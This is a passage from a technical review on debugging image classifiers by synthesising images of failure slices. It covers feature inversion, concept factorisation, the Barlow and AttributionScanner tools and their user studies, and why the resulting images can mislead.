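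The more varied the group, the less its decoded mean shows. *Image as First-Order Norm+Linear Autoregression* (2023) averages the vectors of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and the average decodes to an almost plain grey image. That network was trained to reconstruct images, so its vectors probably follow pixel colours more closely than a classifier's do. *AutoProtoNet* (2022) decodes the class averages that a classifier uses to recognise new classes from a few examples. On one collection of small photographs, the decoded images were generally too blurry to help a person judge whether the network had learned the class, which the paper attributes partly to the low resolution.

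*Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) produces a sharper average by using a separate diffusion model. It averages images in that model's internal space, then optimises the starting noise so that the model generates a picture matching the average. The picture may summarise well what the images have in common, but it can't show what the failing classifier detects, because the classifier plays no part in making it.

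### The most central image, and one target per sub-cluster

An engineer can avoid blending by using the feature vector of one real image, usually the one with the smallest total distance to the others. In the example, a grass photograph has a total distance of 226 and a fence photograph 339, so the target is (4, 0), which represents none of the forty fence photographs. Unlike a mean, this vector is known to be one that an image can produce exactly, and FeatInv matched single photographs better than equal blends of two. The engineer can also compare the inversion with the original image to see what the layer kept, but this doesn't show which of those details the rest of the slice shares. If the dog in the chosen photograph happens to wear a red collar, the inversion may well include it, whether or not the other dogs wear one.

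Splitting the slice first keeps both kinds of error. The best-known version, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), uses activation maximisation. Nguyen and colleagues took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and computed their late-layer feature vectors in a close copy of AlexNet. They reduced these vectors to two dimensions and divided them into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the pixels of the 15 images nearest the centre and used the blurred result, instead of noise, as the starting image for maximising the class score. For "bell pepper", this produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. For "grocery store", some pictures showed rows of fruit and another showed a shopfront. Earlier methods, which ignored the clusters, tended to mix such types in one picture.

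In this method, the clusters affect only the starting point, and the optimisation can move away from it. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a blend of two photographs of different types, the result usually resembled one type or the other. When they started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the result was a whole pepper. They suggest that the network may never have linked stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers are so common that the optimisation drifts towards them. Either could easily happen with a failure slice, because the images a model fails on are often unusual.

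Inversion should drift less in this way because each cluster's mean is the target throughout the run, but the evidence for this is thin. For some hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues found that starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. They tried penalising distance from the cluster's average in feature space, which is in effect an inversion term, but saw no improvement in preliminary experiments.

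The researcher also has to decide how many clusters to make. Nguyen and colleagues set the number by hand and describe finding the true number as an open question. Carter and colleagues tried ordinary clustering for their atlas and judged the images made from cluster centres less interpretable than those made from grid cells. Wang and colleagues avoid fixing the number by repeatedly splitting the data until a group is larger than a chosen size and has an accuracy below a chosen threshold, or until the groups become too small.

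Their clusters also rest on more than the resemblance between feature vectors. If x is an image's last-layer feature vector, y its true label written as ones and zeros, and p the model's predicted probabilities, a simplified version of their method puts two images together when

$$(y - p)\cdot(y' - p')\;\times\; x \cdot x'$$

is large. Suppose the model calls a dog a wolf with 90% confidence and a wolf a dog with 90% confidence. The first factor is then (0.9, −0.9) · (−0.9, 0.9) = −1.62, so the two photographs repel each other even if their feature vectors are identical. Clustering by feature vectors alone would put them in one group. An engineer can use this method to decide which images belong together, then average their ordinary feature vectors to get a target.

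### Subtracting the images the model gets right

None of these targets uses the photographs that the classifier got right. Subtracting the mean of the correct photographs from the mean of the errors gives (2.4, 1.6) − (2.4, 0.2) = (0, 1.4). This isolates the fence and drops the grass, because grass appears in 60% of both the errors and the correct photographs. The grass should drop out in this example, because the classifier fails on 60 of 660 grass photographs, or 9%, which is its error rate on dogs in general. It fails on 40 of 90 fence photographs, or 44%, so only the fence photographs form a failure slice.

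Domino bases its text descriptions on a similar difference, but it subtracts the mean of the whole class, errors included. If the group consists of all the errors in a class with error rate e, the result is (1 − e) times the difference calculated here, so it is shorter but points in the same direction. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the descriptions on slices they had planted in natural images. Among thousands of phrases, the correct name or a synonym ranked first for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on the type of slice, and in the top ten for 49% to 57%. A difference between means can therefore identify what sets a slice apart, at least in CLIP's feature space. Turning such a difference into a picture is harder than matching it to a phrase.

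The difference is usually not a feature vector that any image could produce. In many networks, the layers output only zero or positive numbers, while a difference can contain negative ones. The engineer can treat the difference as a direction and search for an image whose features have a large component along it, which is activation maximisation. Or they can add the difference to the feature vector of a real image and invert the sum. *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (2016) does this to add an attribute to a photograph. It subtracts the mean features of images without the attribute from the mean features of images with it, then moves the photograph's features along the difference. The paper notes that adding and subtracting vectors works better in deep layers, but earlier layers retain more of the detail needed to reconstruct the image.

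The method also requires the two sets to differ only in the attribute, which is hard to achieve with errors. If the correct photographs were mostly taken by day and the errors mostly at night, darkness will appear in the difference whether or not it causes the failures. Engineers can remove known differences, such as time of day, camera or hospital, by choosing correct images that match the errors in those respects.

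Sometimes the errors lack something that the correct images have. For example, the missed cases of collapsed lung in the first section often had no chest drain, so the difference would point towards "less drain", which is hard to show in an image. Reversing the subtraction gives a direction towards the drain itself, and it makes sense to synthesise images for both directions.

A comparison of means can also miss a failure. Suppose a model fails on red cars at night and blue cars by day, in equal numbers, and gets the other two combinations right, also in equal numbers. Half of the errors show red cars and half show night scenes, and the same is true of the correct images. If the encoder records colour and time of day separately, the difference between the two means is zero.

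### Concept directions

Factorisation splits the feature vectors into parts instead of splitting the images into groups. Fel and colleagues combine MACO with CRAFT, a method that stacks the feature vectors into a table A and approximates it as

$$A \approx U W, \qquad U, W \ge 0$$

Each row of W is a direction, called a *concept*, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one image or patch. In the example, two concepts, (1, 0) for grass and (0, 1) for fence, reproduce the 100 errors exactly. A photograph of a dog on grass behind a fence would get a positive amount of both, whereas clustering would have to assign it to one group.

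Concepts found in the errors alone may be unrelated to the failure. The engineer can identify the relevant ones by comparing each concept's average amount in the errors and in the correct photographs. Grass averages 2.4 in both sets, while fence averages 1.6 in the errors and 0.2 in the correct photographs. This comparison gives the same answer as the subtraction but keeps the concepts separate, and the individual amounts in U would also reveal the failure on red and blue cars. However, the engineer has to choose the number of concepts, and a method restricted to positive amounts cannot directly represent an absence.

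Fel and colleagues synthesised images to match concept directions in a ResNet50 and displayed each beside the real patches where the concept was strongest. Their study with people used output-layer units, so it did not test the concept images. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) selects single features associated with the failures, without factorisation.

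### Whose feature vectors to invert

Many slice discovery methods cluster images in the embedding space of a separate encoder such as CLIP and output a mean vector for each group. Inverting that vector produces an image of the features CLIP encodes for the slice, which may not match the classifier's. If CLIP distinguishes fences from grass and the classifier doesn't, the image may show a clear fence that corresponds to nothing in the classifier.

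The engineer can use CLIP to group the photographs, then discard CLIP's vectors, run the photographs through the failing model and compute the target from that model's feature vectors. This requires access to the model's internal layers. Domino needs only the model's predictions, so an engineer who reaches the model through a web service can still find a group of errors but may have only CLIP's vectors to compute a target from. An image synthesised from that target can help show what the photographs have in common, but not how the failing model represents them.

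How much the model's own vectors are likely to show depends on why the model fails. The advantage that Eyuboglu and colleagues found for outside encoders on natural images also appeared on chest X-rays, and it again shrank where the classifier relied on a spurious feature. Inverting the failing model's vectors therefore seems most promising when an engineer suspects a spurious feature. If the errors come from a rare kind of image, the model may encode too little about it for an inversion to show much.

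Getting a readable picture from CLIP also depends on the search method. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) synthesises images by maximising their cosine similarity to a CLIP vector. According to the paper, ordinary inversion of such a vector typically produces noise-like patterns. The method steers the search towards interpretable pictures, so a clear result is not evidence that CLIP responds only to clear pictures.

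### Starting from a real image

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph and exaggerates one feature in it. The technique is activation maximisation with a penalty borrowed from inversion. If x₀ is the photograph, v the direction to amplify and ℓ an early layer, it looks for the image x that maximises

$$f_v(x) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0) \rVert$$

The first term is the response along v. The second keeps the new image's early-layer representation close to the photograph's. At every step the method applies the same 16 random crops, with added noise, to both images and averages the results.

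When the paper measures closeness in pixels instead of in an early layer, faint patterns spread over the whole picture, and when it uses a very late layer, the picture fills with invented objects. A large λ leaves the photograph almost unchanged, while a small one lets the optimisation redraw it. The useful range of λ varies between models but hardly between photographs, so one setting can work for a whole slice.

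The result is easier to read than an image generated from noise, because it has a normal layout and the viewer can compare it with the original. The paper applies the method to misclassified photographs by amplifying the wrong class that the network predicted. For a photograph of a barber's shop classified as a truck, the amplified picture suggests that the network mistook a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. In an archery photograph classified as a chainsaw, it seems to have mistaken orange-tipped arrows for the handle and their grey shafts for the blade. These hypotheses are plausible, but the paper doesn't report removing the curtain or the arrows to see whether the prediction changes.

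Amplification can also create what the viewer is looking for. In a photograph of an iguana, the paper amplifies the classes that the network considered least likely, including "school bus". The image changes substantially, and a viewer might conclude that the network had detected something like a bus. But a photograph that already shows the feature at full strength may not change at all, so the amount of change doesn't measure how much of the feature was there. The proposed remedy is to show the changes only where an attribution map marks the original photograph as important for the feature, on a scale set by many images, because scaling each map separately would make even the weakest traces look strong.

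The paper's test with people covered single units in a middle layer of InceptionV1, not slices. For each of 50 units, participants saw an explanation of why one photograph activated the unit, then chose which of two similar photographs would also activate it. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the real image that activated the unit most, and 58.4% with an accentuated image. About 100 people took part in each condition. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but its standard errors are about 5 percentage points, twice the gap between the two kinds of explanation. The design also favoured accentuation, because the researchers deliberately chose to explain photographs that were unlike the top real image.

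For a failure slice, the starting photograph can be the central image of a sub-cluster. The direction can represent the slice's difference from the correct images, a concept, or the wrongly predicted class. Anything the optimisation leaves unchanged, including the background and colours, comes from the starting photograph, and a viewer can mistake it for something the slice shares. Starting from several photographs reduces this risk, because only the changes that recur are candidates for a shared feature. Like MACO's fixed magnitudes, the penalty may suppress a spurious feature, as the paper acknowledges.

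### A procedure

1. Split the slice. Cluster the errors, look at a few real images from each cluster, and calculate its error rate with the correctly classified images of the same kind included. Set aside any cluster that the model handles as well as the rest.
2. Choose the encoder. Use whichever one groups the images best to decide membership, then compute the targets from the failing model's feature vectors if its layers are accessible.
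3. Choose the contrast. Pick correctly classified images of the same class that resemble the errors in every respect already known to be irrelevant, and calculate the difference in both directions.
4. Invert several targets: each cluster's mean, its most central image and the difference. Repeat each from several starting points, and treat the correct images in the same way for comparison. If a cluster's mean is much further from its nearest member than the members are from one another, split the cluster again.
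5. Keep the settings on record with every image: the list of photographs behind the target, the encoder and layer, the objective, the prior and its strength, the starting noise or photograph, and the number of images made but not shown.

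## Error-analysis tools built on visual summaries, and what their users made of them

Two published tools show synthesised images to people who are looking for a model's failures. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues) introduces Barlow, which uses activation maximisation to exaggerate, in real photographs, a feature whose value helps to predict the errors. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) instead uses feature inversion, with a slice's average feature vector as the target. Users liked both tools, but neither team tested how well people did without the synthesised images.

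### How Barlow isolates a group of errors

Barlow examines one class at a time. An engineer who wants to know which purses a model misses gives it all the photographs labelled "purse". To study false alarms, they give it all the photographs that the model calls "purse". Barlow then works as follows:

1. It runs the photographs through a second network, an adversarially trained ResNet50, and records the feature vector at the second-to-last layer.
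2. It keeps the 20 features with the highest mutual information with the errors, meaning those whose values reveal most about whether the model under study fails.
3. It trains a decision tree to predict the errors from these features. The tree asks questions such as "Is feature 1456 below 0.3641?", with at most three in a row, so that people can follow the resulting rule.
4. It reports the groups whose error rate is well above that of the class and which contain a sizeable share of the errors. In the paper's tests, the thresholds were 10 percentage points and 20% of the errors.
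5. For each feature in the rule, it displays the six photographs with the highest values, a heat map for each, and a version of each in which the feature is amplified.

The heat maps show where in the photograph the feature responds. They are not attribution maps in the usual sense, because they do not show which regions affected the model's prediction.

To rank the groups, Singla and colleagues multiply a group's error rate by its share of all the errors in the class:

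$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{photographs in the group}} \times \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{errors in the class}}$$

If groups were ranked by error rate alone, two photographs that the model got wrong would come out on top, and ranking by share of errors alone would put the whole class first.

For an ordinary ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, when the aim was to find missed objects, a single question produced a group that met both thresholds in 60% of the 1,000 classes, and up to three questions did so in 90%. False alarms were harder to isolate, with a single question succeeding in 21% of classes and up to three in 65%.

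### Why the second network is adversarially trained

Amplifying a feature in an ordinary network often produces changes that people cannot see. Asperti's experiment with CLIP, described earlier, was an example, and Singla and colleagues ran into the same problem with ordinary classifiers. Their solution was to take the features from a network trained to resist small changes to its input. If h is the network, θ its weights, ℓ the loss and D the training data, adversarial training solves

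$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \le \rho} \ell\big(h_\theta(x'),y\big)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the altered version x′ of each photograph that raises the loss most within a distance ρ of the original. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the network classifies this version correctly. Barlow's network used ρ = 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, each value can move by about 0.008, or two of the usual 256 brightness levels.

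A network trained in this way can't rely much on patterns that such a small change would create or erase. The optimiser therefore has to make a larger change to raise one of its features, and larger changes are more likely to be visible. Singla and colleagues cite earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, who found that directly maximising a unit in a robust network was enough to produce recognisable attributes. Barlow therefore uses plain gradient ascent on the photograph, with 500 steps and none of the image priors that ordinary networks need. It limits the total change to a distance of 500, but with pixel values from 0 to 1, an all-black image and an all-white one are only 388 apart, so the limit would allow any image.

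Singla and colleagues offer modest evidence that robust networks give more readable images. They compared a robust network with a standard one on five classes, including water jugs and horned vipers, and judged the robust network's images much easier to interpret, but they did not test this with other people.

Robust training can also reduce accuracy. The robust ResNet50 misclassified 73% of the purses and the ordinary one 31%, so few engineers would deploy the robust model just because its features are easier to visualise. They can still use it as a separate encoder, as Singla and colleagues do. As with CLIP, an amplified buckle then shows what the robust network responds to, and is linked to the failing model only statistically.

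### Purses without a buckle

For the ordinary ResNet50's errors on purses, Barlow selected feature 1456. The model misclassified 30.85% of all purses but 41.79% of those on which the feature was below 0.3641. The class has about 1,300 photographs, so the published rates correspond to roughly 257 errors among 615 photographs below the threshold and 144 among the other 685. The error rate in the second group is 21%, so the model misclassified purses below the threshold about twice as often as the rest.

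The rule is only a threshold on the feature's value. Singla and colleagues supplied the words "purses without a buckle". They concluded from the heat maps and amplified images that the feature responds to buckles, then checked randomly chosen failures from below the threshold and saw no buckle in any of them. The table gives this case and three others. The group sizes and the error rates in the rest of each class are calculated from the published figures.

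| Class | Group, as the paper interprets the feature | Share of the class's photographs | Error rate in the group | Error rate in the rest | Share of the class's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | No buckle | 47% | 42% | 21% | 64% |
| Monastery | No greenery | 22% | 63% | 32% | 35% |
| Baseball | No stitching pattern | 34% | 30% | 0.5% | 97% |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | Water present | 42% | 76% | 59% | 48% |

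Greenery is not part of what makes a building a monastery, so it is a spurious feature. The error rate on monasteries without it is 24.84 points above the class average. Buckles are part of many purses, so Singla and colleagues call the buckle an "overemphasised" feature, meaning that the model relies on it too heavily and neglects the rest of the object. They propose different repairs for the two problems: adding photographs with more varied backgrounds for the monasteries, and masking buckles in the training images for the purses. A person has to decide whether a feature is spurious or overemphasised, because neither the decision tree nor the images distinguish the two.

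Neither case shows what causes the errors. Purses without a buckle may also differ in shape, material or how much of the picture they fill. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and leave causal tests to future work. One such test would be to remove the buckle from photographs the model gets right.

### What the amplified image adds

In the purse example, Singla and colleagues cite both the heat map and the amplified image as evidence for the buckle, so it is hard to tell whether the amplified image was needed. Two of their other examples show more clearly what each contributed. For one feature, the exemplars showed sky, water and ground, any of which could have been the common element. The heat maps highlighted the ground, which was enough to identify it without a synthesised image. For another, the exemplars showed monkeys, and the heat maps highlighted the body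 in one photograph, the tail in another and the face in a third. Amplification strengthened the limbs and tail, so Singla and colleagues concluded that the feature responds to those.

An amplified image can therefore help when a heat map covers several possible features, or different parts in different photographs. But as with feature accentuation, the rest of the picture, including the monkey, comes from the starting photograph.

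In 43 of the 44 failure groups listed in the Barlow paper, the rule selects photographs in which the feature is weak, so the images show something the failures mostly lack. The exception is the swimsuits with water. For purses, the exemplars and amplified images show buckles, while most photographs in the failure group have none. This can be useful, because someone looking only at the failures would have little reason to think of buckles. It can also mislead anyone who takes the amplified image for a picture of what the failures have in common. Inverting the failures' average feature vector probably wouldn't reveal the missing buckle, just as it probably wouldn't reveal a missing chest drain.

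### What crowd workers and engineers made of Barlow

Singla and colleagues first tested the displays on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose 120 groups of photographs from classes with high, medium and low error rates, and took ten features from each group. The 312 workers saw the exemplars, heat maps and amplified images for a feature together. They described the feature in a few words and again at more length, rated how easy this was and how confident they felt, and said which views helped most. Nearly all of the 1,200 displays went to five workers each, which produced 5,971 responses.

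For more than 800 features, the average ratings for both ease and confidence were above 3. The workers preferred the heat maps to the amplified images:

| Most useful view | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Heat maps | 43% |
| Amplified images | 18% |
| Both | 32% |
| Neither | 7% |

Half of the responses therefore gave the amplified images some credit, compared with three quarters for the heat maps. The published examples in which the amplified images did best are features of goldfinches, Afghan hounds, monarch butterflies and zebras. All four have distinctive plumage, coats or wings, which might suit a technique that exaggerates patterns, but four examples are too few to tell.

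A worker can describe a feature easily and confidently and still be wrong. The features had no known meanings to check against, so Singla and colleagues measured how similar the workers' descriptions were to one another, using a standard set of word vectors. Unrelated descriptions score near 0 and identical ones score 1. The paper gives scores for five features that workers found easy to describe and five that they found difficult, and the longer descriptions average 0.42 in both groups. Workers could evidently find a feature easy to describe without agreeing on what it was. For one "easy" feature, shown with photographs that the model had labelled "scuba diver", their short descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

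The second study took place at Microsoft, with 14 engineers, researchers and data scientists who had used machine learning on images. Each spent an hour with Barlow, imagining that their team was about to deploy the robust ResNet50 and needed to know where it failed. The features in this study came from the failing model itself. Participants examined two groups of photographs, and for each group they saw a two-level decision tree, error rates, the photographs at each branch and the feature displays.

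All 14 participants could describe the features for at least one of their two groups, and ten could for both. That all 14 succeeded at least once is weak evidence, because the researchers had picked each participant's first group from those with features that crowd workers found easy. The other four struggled because some features combined several things, such as sky and wires, or because they could not see how a feature's appearance related to its value. They wanted more than five examples.

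The participants also produced specific hypotheses about the errors. One thought that a feature used for seat belts was really a hair detector. Another suspected that the model recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against clean backgrounds. Collecting more data was the most popular remedy, and participants were generally enthusiastic about the tool. Singla and colleagues did not have them carry out the remedies, or check whether the hypotheses were correct.

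Neither study shows how much the synthesised image itself helped, because every crowd worker saw all three views and every engineer had the full tool. The closest evidence is the answers to the question about the most useful view, but these record only what people thought had helped them. To measure the actual benefit, the researchers would have had to give some participants only the exemplars and heat maps, and score everyone's descriptions against a known answer.

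### AttributionScanner, which inverts the average of a slice

AttributionScanner uses the failing classifier's own features and needs no second network. It first computes an attribution map for every photograph with Grad-CAM, a widely used method. It then shrinks the map to the size of the classifier's last feature grid and uses it to weight the grid's cells. If F_ij is the vector in one cell and W_ij its weight, the photograph's feature vector is

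$$F_W = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,F_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} = 1$$

An ordinary average over a 7 by 7 grid gives each cell a weight of about 2%. With attribution weighting, if the map highlights only four cells around a person's mouth, all equally, each gets 25% and the other cells get zero. Photographs with similar weighted vectors therefore have similar content in the areas the classifier used for its prediction, as estimated by Grad-CAM. Xuan and colleagues reduce the vectors to two dimensions and cluster them, making many clusters so that rare slices aren't merged into larger ones.

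The target for each slice is the average of its weighted vectors. The optimisation starts from the pixel average of the slice's photographs instead of noise, and adjusts the image in its Fourier form to minimise the distance to the target plus a total variation penalty. The tool arranges the resulting images in a mosaic, with similar slices near one another. Each tile has the outline of its slice in the two-dimensional layout, and the optimisation sets every pixel outside this outline to zero at each step. A tile's shape therefore does not represent the shape of anything in the photographs.

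This design reduces the averaging problem, because backgrounds that did not affect the predictions no longer dilute the target. But the starting image can leave traces in the tile, and the pixel average of many portraits may already look like a face.

Mistakes in the attribution maps also carry over to the tiles. If Grad-CAM wrongly highlights the mouth, the target will represent mouths and the tile will tend to show them, so agreement between the tile and the maps beside it is not independent confirmation. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge the debate about how reliable attribution methods are, and rely on people to check the results.

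### What the tiles showed in two case studies

Xuan and colleagues worked through two cases with machine-learning experts. In the first, a ResNet50 classified the celebrity portraits in CelebA as grey hair or other hair, with 98.03% accuracy. The tiles for two slices showed patterns the experts recognised as grey hair, and the attribution maps confirmed this. The tiles for several other slices contained no hair, and the experts found that the classifier was using mouths and eyes. Because the classifier got every portrait in these slices right, an engineer who sorted the slices by error rate would have looked at them last.

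The inverted image was less helpful on a slice where the classifier's accuracy was only 72.41%. The image showed colourful patterns with no recognisable content, and the experts turned to the attribution maps, which showed that the classifier was using the background. In another slice, they opened the individual photographs in which the classifier had supposedly missed grey hair and found that the labels were wrong.

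The second case used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The classifier reached 85.74% accuracy. In its worst slice, the tile and the attribution maps together pointed to water backgrounds. In another poor slice, the classifier had mislabelled many waterbirds as landbirds because of the land behind them. The experts knew beforehand that the classifier probably relied on backgrounds and were asked to set this knowledge aside, so the case is more a demonstration than a test of discovery.

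Xuan and colleagues then used the experts' annotations to retrain the classifiers. They added noise to the regions that the attribution maps marked as important in the spurious slices, which made those regions less useful for learning the class. Accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 89.57% with six annotated slices, and to 90.41% when the tool also spread the annotations to similar slices. Accuracy on hair colour barely changed, from 98.03% to 98.08% at best, although a separate measure of reliance on relevant regions improved in both cases. The annotations were useful for Waterbirds, but people might have made the same ones from the attribution maps alone.

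### What the experts said about reading the images

Xuan and colleagues evaluated the tool with ten machine-learning experts, none of whom had co-written the paper. Six had more than five years of experience. The experts thought aloud while using the tool, then discussed it and answered a questionnaire with a seven-point scale. The researchers included questions about feature inversion because they expected synthesised images to be hard to understand at first.

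Of the ten experts, seven strongly agreed and two agreed that feature inversion helped them understand the patterns in a slice. Responses varied more on whether they could understand a slice's contents from the inverted images alone, and two experts were neutral or somewhat disagreed. Eight strongly agreed that the inverted images and the other views together gave them a comprehensive understanding. In their comments, seven were impressed by how the mosaic summarised the slices, and two said that it "highlights model issues intuitively". All ten expressed strong confidence in their findings.

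These ratings are the most direct evidence available on how engineers respond to inverted images of slices, but they measure only opinion. The paper does not report how often an expert's first interpretation of a tile was correct, and the experts' confidence could have come from the attribution maps. Xuan and colleagues considered replacing the tool's mosaic with a scatter plot. They rejected the scatter plot after listing the kinds of information each version provides, without having experts try the two side by side.

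AttributionScanner may be the only published tool that summarises failure slices with inverted images. Newer tools often describe slices in words instead. Four of AttributionScanner's five authors later worked on *VISLIX*, which generates natural-language descriptions and lets users test hypotheses about a slice. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives a vision-language model a collage of real photographs from each cluster and asks it for five words, in order of importance. *GH-ESD* has a model list possible reasons for failure, along with prompts for finding images that match them.

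## Why a plausible reading of the image can be wrong

The experts who tried AttributionScanner were confident in their findings, but a reader can be confident about a synthesised image and still be wrong about the model. The image may contain details that the target doesn't determine, or features that the network encodes but doesn't use in its predictions. It may also show something that the model would classify correctly. An engineer can detect most of these problems by making more images and running them back through the network.

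### Details that change from run to run

Because many images share nearly the same feature vector, a detail in one inversion may be missing from the next. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted the pixels of one photograph, without an image prior, until its feature vector at the second-to-last layer of a standard ResNet-50 nearly matched that of an unrelated photograph. The adjusted photograph still looked almost the same as before. If the target feature vector came from a photograph of a truck and the search started from a photograph of a dog, the result would probably look like the dog.

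Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced an exact version of the effect for class scores. They built an invertible network that computes as many output numbers as the image has pixel values, uses 1,000 of them as class scores and leaves the rest unused. Because every output corresponds to one image, they could combine the class scores of one photograph with the unused numbers of another and calculate the image that produces both. That image looked like the photograph that supplied the unused numbers, but the network gave it exactly the class probabilities of the other photograph. The network classified ImageNet images about as well as an ordinary ResNet18, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. A gradient search on an ordinary ResNet152 gave similar results, though the scores matched only approximately.

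Details that the target doesn't determine can change with the starting point, so the engineer should compare several runs. Suppose such a detail has an even chance of appearing in each run, independently of the others. It will appear in all of five runs about 3% of the time. But a reader who checks ten such details has a 27% chance of finding at least one that appears in all five. With ten runs, the chance of finding one that appears in every run falls to about 1%, so extra runs are most useful when the reader has no particular detail in mind.

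Runs that start from noise can also agree because the same prior shaped them all. Starting from different photographs, as Engstrom and colleagues did, is a stricter test. If each result looks like its own starting photograph, the target has little influence on what the reader sees. Inverting correctly classified photographs also helps, because a detail that the prior adds everywhere will appear in those inversions too.

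Defenders of synthesised images argue that variation among the images is informative. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, used sets of different images to find which changes barely affect a unit's response. Some units in the early layers of the VGG-19 network responded almost equally wherever the light and dark bands of a pattern fell. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference picture while keeping a substantial part of a unit's response. Both papers study the responses of single units, so their methods are closer to activation maximisation than to inversion.

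In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's 1,000 class scores plus random noise. Changing the noise mostly altered an object's pose, size and position. The generator often mirrored a picture left to right but did not turn it upside down, which suggests that the scores contain little information about which way a dog is facing. A detail that stays the same in every sample is weaker evidence about what the scores contain because, as Teterwak and colleagues point out, the generator may miss subtle variations if it was not trained to reproduce them.

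Another reply is to invert a network whose feature vectors constrain the image more tightly. Engstrom and colleagues repeated their experiment with an adversarially trained network, the kind that Barlow uses. The resulting images now consistently resembled the target photograph, even from different starting photographs. When the researchers allowed only small changes to the starting photograph, the search could no longer get close to the target. This helps with debugging only if the failing model was itself adversarially trained.

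*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generates images by matching the late layers of several networks at once. Images matched to a single network remained unrecognisable, but some ways of matching several networks produced recognisable ones. According to the paper, this is because joint matching favours what the task requires over the peculiarities of any one network. That is a drawback for debugging, since the failure may come from one of those peculiarities.

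### Features the network keeps but does not use

Even a detail that recurs in every run may have nothing to do with the error, because inversion fits the image to the whole feature vector, while the last layer uses only part of it.

In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the feature vector z just before the last layer has 2,048 numbers. The last layer turns them into 1,000 class scores:

$$s = Wz + b$$

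W has one row of 2,048 weights for each class, and b has one constant per class. Adding a vector n to the feature vector z changes the class scores by Wn, so every score stays the same when Wn = 0. With 1,000 classes, this condition gives 1,000 equations in 2,048 unknowns, so the solutions form a space of at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 dimensions. With only two classes, the space has at least 2,046 dimensions.

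The inversion objective makes no distinction between these directions and the rest. If P is the projection onto the space that the rows of W span, the squared distance splits into two parts:

$$\lVert \Phi(x) - z \rVert^2 = \lVert P(\Phi(x) - z) \rVert^2 + \lVert (I-P)(\Phi(x) - z) \rVert^2$$

Only the first part can affect the class scores, but the optimisation gives equal weight to reducing both. The number of directions, 1,048, doesn't show how much of a real photograph's vector lies along them. Anyone with access to W can measure that by projecting the slice's vectors onto those directions.

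Even less of the vector matters for a particular mistake. If a is the wrong class and c the right one, the gap between their scores is

$$s_a - s_c = (w_a - w_c)\cdot z + (b_a - b_c)$$

where w_a and w_c are the two classes' rows in W. Only the component of z along w_a − w_c decides which of the two wins. The other components can matter only by letting a third class overtake both.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a reader. A model classifies a photograph of a dog as a wolf, and its feature vector has values of 5 for fur, 4 for a wire fence and 3 for snow. There are no constants.

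| Feature | Amount in the photograph | Weight for "wolf" | Weight for "dog" | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

"Wolf" scores 11 and "dog" scores 8, and the whole difference comes from the snow. An image that shows the fur and the fence without the snow has a squared mismatch of 9, while one that shows the fur and the snow without the fence has a squared mismatch of 16. If the prior makes it hard to show all three, the optimisation will tend to leave out the snow. A reader would then see a furry animal behind a fence and might well conclude that the fence caused the error.

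Teterwak and colleagues found that a network's class scores can preserve information that it doesn't use to classify. Adding the same constant to every class score doesn't change the class probabilities, so training doesn't push a network to record anything in that constant. But when they added a constant to the scores of an adversarially trained ResNet152 and reconstructed the photograph again, this mainly changed the contrast and sharpness. Brightening the original photographs also shifted this network's scores. If the reconstructions of a slice were all unusually dark, a reader would learn something about the scores, but not why the model chose the wrong class.

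To test whether the model uses a feature, the engineer can move the feature vector a little in that feature's direction and see whether the gap between the two classes' scores changes. At the second-to-last layer, the engineer can calculate the change without an image. For each unit of movement along a direction v of length 1, the gap changes by (w_a − w_c) · v, where w_a and w_c are the final layer's weight vectors for the two classes. At earlier layers, the change varies between photographs, so the engineer must measure it on the photographs in the slice.

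*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) combines such a measurement with inversion. It turns a phrase such as "perched on rock" into a direction in the classifier's feature space and measures how much the class scores change along it. It then shifts a photograph's feature vector far in that direction and inverts the result with MACO. In the published examples, the image for "perched on rock" emphasises rock-like textures, and the one for "vibrant blue plumage" emphasises blue and feather-like structures. The scores provide the evidence that the classifier uses a direction. The image helps to confirm what the direction represents, but the rock image would probably look just as rocky if the last layer gave its direction no weight.

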